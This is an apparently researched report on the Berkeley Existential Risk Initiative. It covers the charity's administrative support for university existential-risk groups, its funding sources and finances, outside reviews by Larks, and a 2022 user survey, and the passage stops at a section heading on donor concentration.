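# Funding, Outside Evaluations and Criticisms of BERI's University Collaborations Program

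## What is BERI, and what does its university program do?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free administrative and practical help to university researchers who work on existential risks. These are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of the researchers' work is on artificial intelligence, and some is on biosecurity and other dangers. BERI's core staff hire people, buy equipment, sign contracts, pay invoices and keep the accounts, but they do not do the research themselves.

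Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, founded BERI in 2017. He incorporated it that February, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. Sawyer Bernath joined the charity in 2019 and began running it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022). (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.) Elizabeth Cooper, who became deputy director in 2023, is now executive director, according to BERI's 2026 advert for a deputy director and her EA Forum profile. The leadership may soon change again, because the new deputy is meant to be able to run BERI within one to two years.

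Nearly all the public information about BERI comes from BERI. Rice noted the shortage of outside coverage when he compiled the chronology, and Bernath himself made the last edit to the EA Forum's entry, in July 2022. This hardly matters for dates and job titles, but it matters more for claims about how useful the work is.

### The problem with university administration

A university normally holds an academic's grant and spends it under its own rules. Those rules suit salaried posts and approved suppliers, but work much less well for unusual, small or urgent requests.

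*Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (Bernath, 2022) lists such requests. A group may want to hire a software engineer, graphic designer, web developer or copy editor. It may also want to pay a contractor in another country, keep up a monthly software subscription, or buy from a supplier that the university does not support. Bernath's most striking example is a research assistant whom a group needs for one month, at two days' notice. Universities forbid or nearly forbid some of these requests, and handle others so slowly that the researcher gives up. Bernath counts morale among the benefits of removing the obstacle, because the stuck tasks are often ones that researchers care about.

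Nothing on that list is specific to existential risk; a professor of development economics also needs copy editors. Bernath asked in his post whether the same service would help researchers on global poverty or animal welfare. He considered whether existential risk researchers make stranger demands on their universities than other people do, but thought this unlikely. Peter Wildeford replied that his impression was that effective altruists who work on the long-term future are much more often based at universities than those who work on other causes. If that is right, BERI specialises in existential risk because of where its intended users work, and the service itself is general.

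### One hire, from request to payment

Bernath mentioned the two-day hire in a single line and did not name the group. But BERI's job adverts for its own staff list the tasks involved in such a hire, which gives a rough idea of how the process works.

1. The academic writes to a contact at BERI and explains who is needed, for what, and from when. The exchange can be quite informal: in BERI's survey of its users in January 2022, one respondent praised a contact for quick replies by email and Slack, a workplace messaging service.
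2. BERI's staff work out where the pay will come from. They keep a separate budget for each project, so if a donor has already given BERI money for this group, they can check what is left. Otherwise the cost has to fall on BERI's own funds or wait for new fundraising.
3. Someone finds the assistant. Two days is realistic only if the academic already has a person in mind. If not, BERI can advertise the job and run a hiring round, which takes longer.
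4. BERI decides on the legal form of the job and draws up the contract. The assistant may be an employee or an independent contractor, and the law limits the choice. California's AB 5, for example, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer can show otherwise. For someone abroad, BERI may need an employer of record, a firm that formally employs a person on another organisation's behalf. The contract may also have to settle who owns the resulting work.
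5. The assistant starts, and works day to day with the research group.
6. BERI pays the wages or the invoice, reimburses expenses, and records everything for its tax filings and annual audit.

This arrangement saves time because the university does not sign the contract or run the payroll, though an assistant who needs a building pass or a university login presumably still has to wait for one. BERI has taken on the legal duties, which is why its advert asks for someone who can learn employment law, cross-border payments and the accounting rules for charities.

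A 2026 vacancy at Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory, led by Jaime Fernández Fisac, gives an idea of the scale. The lab wanted a part-time assistant for research operations, publications and outreach. Cooper's notice, *BERI is currently hiring for two roles*, offered ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour for a first term of six months, with BERI as the hirer. Wages for the term would total between about $9,000 and $13,000. Any extension depended on successful fundraising, so although BERI's help with a hire is free to the researcher, someone still has to fund the salary.

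Quick help depends on staff who can drop what they are doing. In *BERI is Hiring*, Cooper (2024) used her time records from her previous year as deputy director to show that she spent 35% of her hours on direct support of university groups: check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchases. She classed about half of BERI's work as unplanned, including new requests from researchers. In one two-week period she logged 80 entries, lasting from one minute to two and a half hours.

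Cooper and Bernath both distinguish these core staff, who run BERI, from the larger number of employees who work inside research groups. In *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (2022), Bernath noted that everyone BERI had hired in the previous three years worked in a particular group and had no part in running the charity. A headcount that includes these employees therefore overstates how many people are available to handle professors' requests.

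### How groups get in

BERI finds many of its users through open calls. In May 2020, Bernath invited applications from research groups and individual researchers working on "long-termist projects", meaning projects aimed at the long-term future (*BERI seeking new collaborators*, 2020). He also offered BERI's help to people trying new ways of working during the Covid-19 pandemic. BERI made further calls in 2021, 2022 and 2023. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (2023) invited university-affiliated groups and individual academics whose research "aligns with BERI's mission". The services included buying equipment, software and food, hiring experts, and the use of an Uber account for travel.

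Successful applicants begin with a limited trial collaboration. Some of these become standing collaborations, in which BERI supports the group indefinitely. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had become standing collaborations by the end of 2021. They joined three larger partners: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Fisac's laboratory at Princeton was one of the trial groups that year, and BERI was still hiring for it in 2026.

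Once BERI accepts a group, it mostly does what the group asks. It does not set a research agenda or judge each request on its scientific merits, and it is likely to refuse only requests that would break the law or come close to it. BERI therefore judges which research deserves help almost entirely when it chooses groups. This suits a service that is meant to be fast, since reviewing every purchase for its likely effect on human survival would soon make BERI as slow as the university. Donors to the program must trust BERI to choose the right academics and trust those academics to ask for sensible things.

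BERI's support depends on a person's affiliation, so people can lose it when they change organisations. One respondent to the 2022 survey no longer qualified for help after leaving an organisation that BERI supported, and had to move the administration of their work elsewhere.

### The change of direction in 2019

BERI supported academics from the start, but for its first two years it also made grants. It announced a grants program in September 2017, with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. BERI made larger grants after Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave it money to pass on. According to Timelines Wiki, the program awarded $800,000 in January 2018 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in the San Francisco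 Bay Area, partly to help it buy a permanent venue. BERI also made computing grants and, in autumn 2018, held a competition for grants to individuals.

In August 2019 BERI announced that other teams would take over its role in Tallinn's grants to organisations. Critch was to oversee the transfer and expected to keep advising Tallinn. Much of the work passed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a new body that BERI started with money originally from Tallinn. At first BERI's board members also advised the fund, but by 2021 it had a separate team.

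BERI kept the university collaborations and small grants to individuals connected with them, and dropped most of its other work. Bernath took over a few months later. By then BERI still chose which academics to help, but no longer decided which independent organisations should receive a rich donor's money. Praise or criticism of BERI from 2018 may therefore concern work it no longer does.

### Three streams of money

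BERI's history leaves its accounts hard to read, because three quite different kinds of spending appear under one name.

The university program is the service described above. To run it, BERI pays for its core staff's time and for whatever it buys for groups out of its own funds. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $70,000 for the program so that BERI could take more groups into its 2024 cohort.

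BERI also hosts projects that have their own donors. A donor can give money for a particular project to BERI, which then employs the people and handles the accounts. This is called fiscal sponsorship when the project is not a legal entity itself. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) records a grant of $713,000 for work on AI risk management frameworks and AI standards. That is about ten times the grant for the university cohort, but it was not available for university support such as buying parts for a robotics laboratory.

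Regranting means passing a donor's money on to other organisations, which BERI did on a large scale until 2019. BERI chose the recipients and handled the paperwork, and the recipients did the funded work.

BERI's university program and its hosted projects can overlap. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, one of BERI's trial collaborators in 2021, was to receive a companion grant for the AI standards work. An academic group can thus use BERI's free services while BERI also holds a donor's money for it.

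General support is donated money that BERI may spend on any part of its work, including its own staff. Earmarked money, which accountants call restricted, is for one named group or project. A single gift can include both. For example, Open Philanthropy's first grant, in July 2017, was for BERI's core staff and its collaboration with CHAI.

Total donations can greatly overstate how much money BERI can spend as it likes. In December 2017 it received about $5 million from Tallinn for its grants program, and two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each. Donors had therefore given BERI about $25 to pass on for every unrestricted dollar.

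Later summaries often combine these funding streams. The EA Forum entry lists what each major donor had given by July 2022, and its figure for Tallinn, the largest donor, explicitly includes both general support and money for collaborations. In the 2023 call for applicants, Cooper put BERI's support for university groups since 2017 at over $6 million. BERI's 2026 home page gives more than $33 million in "program spending" over a slightly longer period. Growth explains some of the gap. But program spending in a charity's accounts usually covers everything done for the charitable purpose, so the larger figure probably also includes hosted projects and the old regranting.

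### A wider scope in 2026

For several years after 2019, BERI described itself as mainly a service for universities. An earlier version of BERI's home page called collaboration with university research groups its "primary focus", and Cooper used nearly the same words in *BERI's 2024 goals and predictions* (2024).

BERI has since described its work more broadly. On its 2026 home page, it offers to support research, policy work and educational initiatives through "university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects". The projects listed there include fellowship programs and policy initiatives as well as university laboratories, and the services now include financial management and grant administration. The job advert from the same year also refers to university research groups "and other projects". When Cooper reported in 2026 that BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries,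 she was apparently counting both university collaborations and sponsored projects, so her figure is not directly comparable with the 37 university groups she reported in January 2024.

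## Who has paid for BERI, and how much has it spent?

BERI took in about $35.4 million between its founding and the end of 2024, and spent about $31.2 million. Most of the money with known donors came from Jaan Tallinn, from a fund he largely finances, and from Open Philanthropy. Donors intended much of the money for regranting or hosted projects.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

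By July 2022, Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million, according to the EA Forum's entry. The December 2017 gift for regranting made up about $5 million of that, which leaves a little over $2 million for everything else in BERI's first five and a half years.

BERI passed the 2017 money on over the next two years. Intellispect, a website that compiles charities' tax filings, lists 18 grants by BERI from 2018 to 2022, totaling $5.92 million. One of these grants, for about $2 million, started the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019. BERI later became one of SFF's regular grantees.

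SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and recommends grants, and donors such as Tallinn then pay them. It uses a method called the S-process, which works roughly as follows:

1. Charities apply, and SFF appoints a panel of independent assessors, whose membership changes regularly. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects records of grants, puts the panel at 6 to 12 people.
2. Each assessor estimates how useful extra money would be to each applicant at each level of funding. The first $100,000 might look very valuable and the fifth much less so.
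3. Software gives each assessor an imaginary budget and spends it in small steps, always on the applicant that the assessor currently rates highest.
4. The assessors discuss the results and revise their estimates. Donors rate the assessors in a similar way, which settles how much money each assessor directs.
5. A charity's recommended grant is the sum of what all the assessors would give it, after any last changes by the donors.

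One assessor's support can be enough for a charity to get a grant. If one assessor directs $120,000 to BERI and the others direct nothing, BERI still gets $120,000. The amount a charity receives can therefore change a lot from round to round as the panel changes.

The table adds up every grant to BERI listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF describes nearly all of them as "general support", but "general support of BERI-CHAI Collaboration" counts here as earmarked because it funds work with one group.

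| Year of round | General support for BERI | Earmarked | Largest earmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $247,000 | $20,000 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| 2021 | none | $1,647,000 | CHAI; Future of Humanity Institute; Stanford Existential Risks Initiative |
| 2022 | none | $328,000 | CHAI; Autonomous Learning Laboratory |
| 2023 | $60,000 | $1,900,000 | CHAI; Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity; MATS |
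| 2024 | $126,000 | $285,000 | Oxford China Policy Lab |
| 2025 | none | $990,000 | Oxford China Policy Lab; ILINA Program |
| 2026 | $549,000 | $2,466,000 | Oxford China Policy Lab |

General support comes to $982,000 out of $8.6 million, or about 11%. BERI got none in three of the seven years, though it may not have applied for any.

The 2026 round was by far the best for BERI's own budget. Tallinn provided $221,000 of the general support, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, $328,000. Money was unusually plentiful that year. SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main round, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Even in this round, the Oxford China Policy Lab, a project that receives its money through BERI, got $1,395,000, about two and a half times BERI's own general support.

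These figures leave out matching pledges, which donors pay only if the project raises money elsewhere. SFF offered BERI's projects $239,000 in matching pledges in 2025 and $786,000 in 2026.

### Open Philanthropy

In its 2017 grant proposal, BERI asked Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, for $403,890 to fund its core team and its work with CHAI, and possibly another $245,810 to expand. Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI was for $403,890.

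Its largest later grants were for MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for ten weeks of research and seminars. It grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and BERI employed the program's directors and handled its money until MATS became a separate charity.

The table lists the Open Philanthropy grants to BERI whose amounts are on record. The last column shows who published each record. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

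| Date | Amount | Purpose | Type | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and work with CHAI | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2019 | $705,000 | CHAI, including machine learning researchers hired by BERI | Earmarked | Longterm Wiki |
| Jan 2020 | $150,000 | Starting new collaborations | General support | Good Ventures |
| May 2021 | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer fellows | Earmarked | Good Ventures |
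| Probably Nov 2021 | $451,571 | Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity group at MIT | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2022 | $100,000 | Esvelt's group | Earmarked | Longterm Wiki |
| Apr 2022 | $1,008,127 | MATS, second cohort | Earmarked | Longterm Wiki |
| Jun 2022 | $400,000 | SERI's summer fellowships | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2022 | $40,000 | Samuel Bowman's language model project at New York University | Earmarked | Longterm Wiki |
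| 2022 | $100,000 | BERI's work in general | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| After Feb 2022 | $500,000 | Interns at CHAI | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |
| After Apr 2022 | $2,047,268 | MATS, third cohort | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2023 | $70,000 | University program, 2024 cohort | Earmarked for the program | Longterm Wiki |
| Feb 2024 | $713,000 | AI risk management frameworks and standards | Earmarked | Longterm Wiki |
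| Undated | $30,000 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | about $59,400 | InterACT Lab | Earmarked | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $7.0 million. The real total is higher, because Open Philanthropy also mentions support in January 2019 in its notices, without giving an amount. The grants up to July 2022 total about $3.6 million. This fits the "more than $3.3 million" that Bernath gave on the EA Forum that month, given that Open Philanthropy later revised some amounts.

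General support came to only $250,000, plus whatever part of the 2017 grant paid for core staff. MATS received $3.06 million. Two grants were meant to bring new academics into the university program: $150,000 in 2020, which Open Philanthropy intended for new collaborations, and $70,000 in 2023. Together they made up $220,000, about 3% of the total.

### Other donors

BERI's first recorded grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in effective altruism. Critch asked for $50,000, and in March 2017 the fund paid $14,838, which was all the money it had. According to Timelines Wiki, the fund's manager found the rest elsewhere, partly from a group of private donors. The fund supported BERI again in 2021.

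The two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 in December 2017 came from the Casey and Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. The Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $100,000 by July 2022. BERI later announced on the EA Forum that it had returned all its FTX money. Bernath's 2022 edit also listed about $5 million under "other funders", whom the entry did not name.

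Tax records are little help in identifying them. Grantable, which searches funders' filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $3.2 million from Founders Pledge and $2.0 million from the National Philanthropic Trust. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust run donor-advised funds, which are accounts where a donor deposits money and later recommends where it should go. SFF has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so much of the $12.9 million is probably already counted in the tables above.

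BERI's *Transparency* page lists donors who have agreed to be named and combines the rest into a single sum for each year.

### Revenue, spending and reserves

US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has BERI's figures for every year from 2017 to 2024. Net assets are what BERI owned at the end of the year minus what it owed.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets | Net assets |
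|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.28m | $0.67m | $7.68m | $7.61m |
| 2018 | $1.67m | $3.84m | $5.88m | $5.44m |
| 2019 | $0.86m | $3.51m | $3.11m | $2.86m |
| 2020 | $1.95m | $2.80m | $2.09m | $2.00m |
| 2021 | $2.80m | $2.45m | $2.45m | $2.37m |
| 2022 | $6.86m | $3.43m | $6.02m | $5.80m |
| 2023 | $7.27m | $6.95m | $6.99m | $6.12m |
| 2024 | $5.76m | $7.57m | $4.55m | $4.31m |

BERI ran deficits in 2018 and 2019 mostly because it was giving away Tallinn's 2017 gift, as he had intended. The 2024 deficit of $1.81 million has a similar explanation. BERI's earmarked reserves fell by $2.0 million that year, while the money it could spend freely rose by about $0.2 million.

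Most of these figures have had an outside check. BERI publishes audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019 it has only a review, a lighter check than an audit, and it lists neither for 2018. In its 2024 return, republished by Siviq, BERI reported that its revenue and spending matched its audited statements.

BERI gave Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, a 2020 spending figure of $3.12 million, about $315,000 more than the figure in its tax return. Neither BERI nor Larks has published an explanation. BERI may have given an estimate before it closed its books, or the two figures may follow different rules about when a grant counts as spent. The tax return's figure of $2.80 million is safer to use, since auditors checked the accounts for that year.

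The figures that BERI gave Larks also allow a calculation of its runway, which is cash and pledges divided by the next year's planned spending. BERI had about $2.4 million and planned to spend $2.0 million in 2022:

$2.4 million ÷ $2.0 million a year = 1.2 years

BERI spent $3.43 million in 2022, far more than planned, and still ended the year with more than twice the reserves it had started with. When a donor brings BERI a new project, both its income and its costs rise, so a budget can soon be out of date.

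Runway also includes money that BERI cannot use freely. At the end of 2022, BERI held $5.80 million in net assets, of which donors had earmarked $5.08 million. At the end of 2024, it had $3.42 million in earmarked money and $0.89 million it could spend freely. If donors stopped giving, BERI could keep paying for some hosted projects after it had run out of money for its own staff.

BERI also earned revenue from "program services", reporting $280,000 in 2023 and $673,000 in 2024. BERI does not specify the services in its returns, but fees from hosted projects are a likely source. Contributions fell from $6.87 million to $4.94 million over the same period.

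### What drove the growth in 2022 and 2023

BERI spent $1.43 million more than it had planned in 2022, much of it on training programs. In April and June of that year, Open Philanthropy gave $1.41 million for MATS and SERI's summer fellowships. The two amounts are so close partly by luck, since BERI may not have spent all of the grant money in 2022, but the grants are large enough to account for most of the overspending.

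Spending then doubled in 2023. The returns for 2023 and 2024 divide it as follows:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3.72m | $3.22m |
| University collaborations, main | $2.26m | $3.73m |
| University collaborations, trial | $0.22m | $0.20m |
| Management and fundraising | $0.75m | $0.42m |
| Total | $6.95m | $7.57m |

BERI spent more than half of its 2023 total on MATS. If it spent about $1 million on MATS in 2022, roughly the size of the April 2022 grant, then MATS accounts for about three quarters of the increase in spending from 2022 to 2023. BERI's largest cost in 2023 was travel, at $1.57 million, which fits with hosting a program that brought scholars to Berkeley.

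Management costs look high in 2023 because they include $389,745 in returned grant money, probably from FTX. Without it, they would have been about $353,000, slightly less than in 2024.

MATS, the project behind most of BERI's growth, has since left. Of the $3.22 million in 2024, BERI paid $1.52 million to MATS Research, the program's new charity, and MATS's *Financial Transparency* page records a further $450,000 from BERI in March 2025. Coefficient Giving now funds MATS directly and gave it $11.8 million in July 2025. SFF's 2026 grants for other hosted projects may replace part of BERI's lost income.

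### The university program's own share

BERI's calls for applicants provide a rough estimate of what the university program cost before 2023. In each call, BERI gave its total support for university groups since 2017: over $1 million in May 2020, over $2 million in 2021, over $4 million in 2022 and over $6 million in 2023. These totals suggest that the program cost about $1 million between the 2020 and 2021 calls, and about $2 million a year from then until the 2023 call. Because the totals are round minimums, these estimates could be off by several hundred thousand dollars.

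By this measure, the program was a small part of BERI at first. It accounted for $1 million of the about $9 million BERI had spent by May 2020, most of which went to regranting. Between the 2020 and 2023 calls, the program made up roughly half of BERI's spending.

BERI spent $2.48 million on its main and trial university programs in 2023, close to the earlier pace, and $3.93 million in 2024, according to its tax returns. That brought the total to about $11 million by the end of 2024, around a third of everything BERI had spent.

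Even that is probably too high for the free service alone. BERI divides all its program spending between MATS and the two university lines, so its other hosted projects, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab and the AI standards work, must fall under "university collaborations". The main university line also includes grants to other organisations, which rose from $296,000 in 2023 to $854,000 in 2024, accounting for more than a third of the line's growth. The trial program cost only about $200,000 a year.

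The "$33M+" in program spending on BERI's 2026 home page must cover the whole charity. BERI had spent $31.2 million by the end of 2024, including management and fundraising, so its program spending was somewhat less. A few million dollars more in 2025 would take program spending past $33 million. BERI spent nearly $7 million of it on MATS in 2023 and 2024 alone.

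## What have reviewers, funders and users concluded?

Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer who asked BERI for its budget figures, assessed AI safety charities every year from 2016 to 2021. He came to like BERI, and in 2021 it was probably his second choice for a donation. BERI's funders have published much less of their reasoning. Its users were enthusiastic in a January 2022 survey, but BERI ran the survey itself.

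### How Larks judged charities

Larks wrote for donors who wanted to choose among AI safety charities but could not interview the researchers themselves. His background is in investment, and he compared his role to a securities analyst's. Each year he read many papers, grouped them by organisation, and compared each organisation's output with its budget. He also estimated each organisation's runway to see how urgently it needed money.

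He relied mostly on public information, plus answers to a few simple questions he emailed. He focused on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach. He also thought AI safety would advance mainly by persuading other AI researchers, and that good technical work was the way to persuade them.

This method suits a research institute much better than a support charity. If BERI hired an engineer for CHAI and a paper came out three months sooner as a result, Larks would credit the paper to CHAI, and readers could not tell from the paper that BERI had sped it up. In 2019 he listed some papers that BERI had supported, but warned that he might have missed others because authors tended not to mention this help on the front page. BERI was also relaxed about credit, so some authors did not mention it at all. Even a complete list would not show how many of the papers would have appeared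 anyway.

The 2020 review did include one paper by someone at BERI. Critch, BERI's founder, wrote this long research agenda with David Krueger, an AI researcher, and Larks encouraged people to read it. But a donor can learn little from the paper's quality about how well BERI runs payroll for other people.

### From no entry to second choice

The 2017 review has no entry on BERI, which was then less than a year old. Larks wrote one in 2018 and showed BERI a draft. After he published the review, BERI asked him to remove the entry. He complied "reluctantly", as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate, so the original entry was probably favourable. Larks did not say why BERI made the request. BERI may not have wanted donations from the public, since it told him a year later that it was not seeking them.

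Larks's 2019 entry mostly described BERI's grants, although BERI had already decided to hand that work over. By 2020 BERI mainly served universities and was asking the public for money, and he called its work "potentially a pretty attractive task". He used almost the same words in 2021.

Larks ended each review with his own donation plans, written in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. BERI does not appear in the plans for 2017 or 2019, or in what remains of the 2018 text. In 2020 he called BERI "very promising" and said he would probably donate to it, along with CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund. His one concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation". He had known Critch well but knew very little about Bernath.

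In 2021 he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and wrote that BERI "probably would have been my second pick". He was judging where extra money would be useful, not ranking all the organisations by quality. He thought many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others disclosed too little for him to assess. BERI had reserves for little more than a year, well within what he considered reasonable for a charity asking for donations.

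There are two reasons to discount this second place a little. Larks had many conflicts of interest by 2021, some of which he could not disclose, and he told readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation. He had also asked the organisations he contacted which other organisation they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer, so BERI had no comparable support from its peers.

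Larks was short of time by then and advertised for a research assistant to help with the next review. The 2021 edition appears to have been the last. It came out before BERI's spending nearly tripled in two years, so his favourable view applies to a much smaller charity with fewer hosted projects.

### Why he liked the model, and where he hesitated

Larks valued university groups because they connect AI safety to mainstream academic research. He also thought they risked being inefficient because they depend on a central university and their academics are fairly free to work on whatever interests them. He saw BERI as an appealing way for donors to support these groups "in a targeted fashion".

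His reviews contain good examples of the first problem. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, told him that it could not hire a researcher until it had the money for the entire contract, usually four or five years. BERI can hire someone for a few months. In 2021 Larks reported that Oxford had temporarily banned the Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, for reasons he did not know. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money to BERI for its work with the institute that same year, so donors could still pay for some of what the institute needed.

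It is less clear that BERI helps with the second problem. In 2020 Larks hoped its support would keep academics focused on existential risk in a way that direct grants might not. But he noted a year later that BERI rarely refuses its groups' requests. An academic who drifts towards other topics can presumably still get help with them, at least until BERI reconsiders the whole collaboration.

Because BERI judges groups rather than projects, Larks advised donors who disliked the groups to give elsewhere. In 2019, for example, he thought research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was not focused enough to deserve donations for work on AI risk, so a donor who agreed with him but gave BERI general support could have ended up paying for the centre's expenses. By 2020 he had a higher opinion of the centre, and that year he noted that his planned gift to BERI would indirectly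 support it.

BERI allowed donors to earmark money for a particular collaboration, but Larks guessed that this would make almost no difference for small donors. Suppose BERI plans to spend $50,000 of its own money on each of two groups, and a donor gives $1,000 for the first group only. BERI can then spend $49,000 of its own on the first group and $51,000 on the second. The first group still gets $50,000 in total, and the donor has in effect given $1,000 to the second.

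This depends on BERI having planned to spend at least $1,000 of its own money on the first group. If other donors' earmarked gifts already cover everything BERI spends on a group, BERI has no money of its own to move, and the new gift adds to the group's budget. Most of BERI's reserves in later years were earmarked, so Larks's guess may have been too pessimistic for some groups.

### What funders' decisions show

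Funders usually examine a charity before funding it, so their grants are some evidence of its quality. Nick Beckstead was managing the Long-Term Future Fund in March 2017, when BERI received the fund's whole balance. By that December, according to Larks, the fund had made only one small grant related to AI safety and still held the other 96% of its money. If that grant was BERI's, as seems likely, Beckstead was quite selective. But he also worked at Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant to BERI in July 2017, so the two early grants may partly reflect one person's opinion.

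In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, by then run by a different team, recommended $250,000 for BERI. This was about 5% of the money the fund granted that year, and only two of its grants were larger. The 2021 grant is better evidence than the 2017 one because more people were involved and they had several years of BERI's work to look at.

Open Philanthropy has given far more, but its public explanations are very short. It wrote only that its $150,000 general support grant in 2020 was meant to help BERI establish new collaborations. Claire Zabel investigated the grant, but someone else wrote the page about it, and BERI's staff reviewed that page before publication. The page contains no assessment of BERI's earlier collaborations.

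On the page for its $70,000 grant towards the 2024 cohort, Open Philanthropy wrote that BERI's services would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". This is a reason to expect the program to be useful, but the page has no figures on how many researchers had used it or how much time they had saved.

Larks thought highly of Open Philanthropy's staff but often complained that they published little of their reasoning. Repeated grants suggest that capable people were satisfied with BERI, perhaps because of private information, but outsiders can't check why. The grants for the university program were also small by Open Philanthropy's standards, so it would have lost relatively little money if they were a mistake.

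The larger grants are weaker evidence about the program than their size suggests. A funder that pays BERI to employ engineers for CHAI must think well of CHAI and trust BERI to handle the money, but it may have no opinion on whether BERI is good at choosing new academics to help.

### What users told BERI

BERI sent its survey to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. It mostly chose people it had helped recently, including 47 in 2021, and added some who had worked closely with it before then. The survey was anonymous, and 28 people replied, all in January 2022.

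BERI asked them to think about their own projects that had received its help, and to estimate what would have happened without it. These are the average answers:

| Question | Average answer | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects that probably would not have happened without BERI | 35% | 28 |
| Share that would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researcher's time or effort | 54% | 28 |
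| Share that BERI made slower or more difficult | 1% | 23 |

The first two figures add up to 89%, so BERI's help apparently made little difference to about 11% of projects. The 1% comes from one person, who answered 20%. The other 22 people who answered that question all answered zero.

Respondents mostly commented on speed and ease. One described help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another was unsure whether they could have set up an organisation without BERI. Others mentioned that BERI required little administrative time from them and was willing to support experiments.

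Five of the ten favourable comments praised the respondent's contact at BERI. BERI removed the names, so the comments could refer to one employee or several. Either way, they fit Larks's worry about how much depended on one person, because users who are delighted with a contact may be less happy if that contact leaves.

Only four people's answers appear under the question about what they disliked, and two of those are not really complaints. One person wished there were more of BERI, and another could not think of anything. A third found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not", and thought following their own intuition would sometimes have been better. BERI cut this person's example to protect their identity. The fourth was the respondent who lost BERI's support after changing organisations. BERI left out one other comment because it could not make it anonymous.

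### How far to trust the survey

The respondents were receiving a free service and presumably wanted it to continue, so they had an incentive to make it look valuable. Anonymity makes it easier to be frank but does not remove that incentive. With so few collaborations, some respondents may have suspected that BERI would recognise their comments.

Just over half of the people BERI asked did not reply. The average answer to the first question would fall from 35% to about 17% if all 30 of them had answered 0%, and rise to about 69% if they had all answered 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but satisfied users may well have been more willing to reply, which would make the true average somewhat lower than 35%. BERI's focus on people it had helped recently probably raised the average, because anyone who had tried the service and given up on it was less likely to receive the survey.

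The percentages are also averages across people, although the headline results describe them as shares of projects. If one researcher had a single project that needed BERI and another had 19 that did not, their answers of 100% and 0% would average 50%, but only 5% of the projects (one in 20) would have depended on BERI. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its results wrongly assume that every collaborator had the same number of projects. The percentages could be too high or too low, depending on whether BERI's heaviest users found it less or more essential than the others did.

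Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without BERI. The person who lost its support moved their work to another organisation, so at least one user had an alternative. Some projects that "would not have happened" might have gone ahead with a different charity handling the paperwork.

The survey did not measure how large the benefits were. A "project" could be a new research program or a single purchase, and a delay could be an afternoon or a year. BERI did not count the projects, so we can't calculate a cost per project from its accounts. It also did not ask whether the projects reduced existential risk, a question the researchers would have found much harder to answer.

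Still, these flaws would have to be very large to overturn the finding that BERI saved many of its users time. Even if BERI had made no difference to any project of the people who did not reply, the average share of projects that it made possible or easier would be about 43%. The finding also fits what users wrote and what one would expect from a service that bypasses slow university procedures.

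An independent researcher could measure the benefit more directly by asking both successful and unsuccessful applicants to BERI's open calls to record how long it takes them to hire an assistant or pay a foreign contractor, and what they do when they cannot. BERI may choose applicants who are better organised to begin with, so the comparison would work best among those it narrowly accepted or rejected.

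## How strong are the criticisms about donors, accountability and growth?

Hardly anyone has publicly criticized BERI by name. Larks worried in 2020 that it was close to a one-man operation, and a few users made mild complaints in BERI's own survey. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that BERI has few problems, because most people who know it closely either use its free service or fund it. The case against BERI therefore comes mostly from its accounts, its grants and what it has chosen to publish.

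### How few donors?

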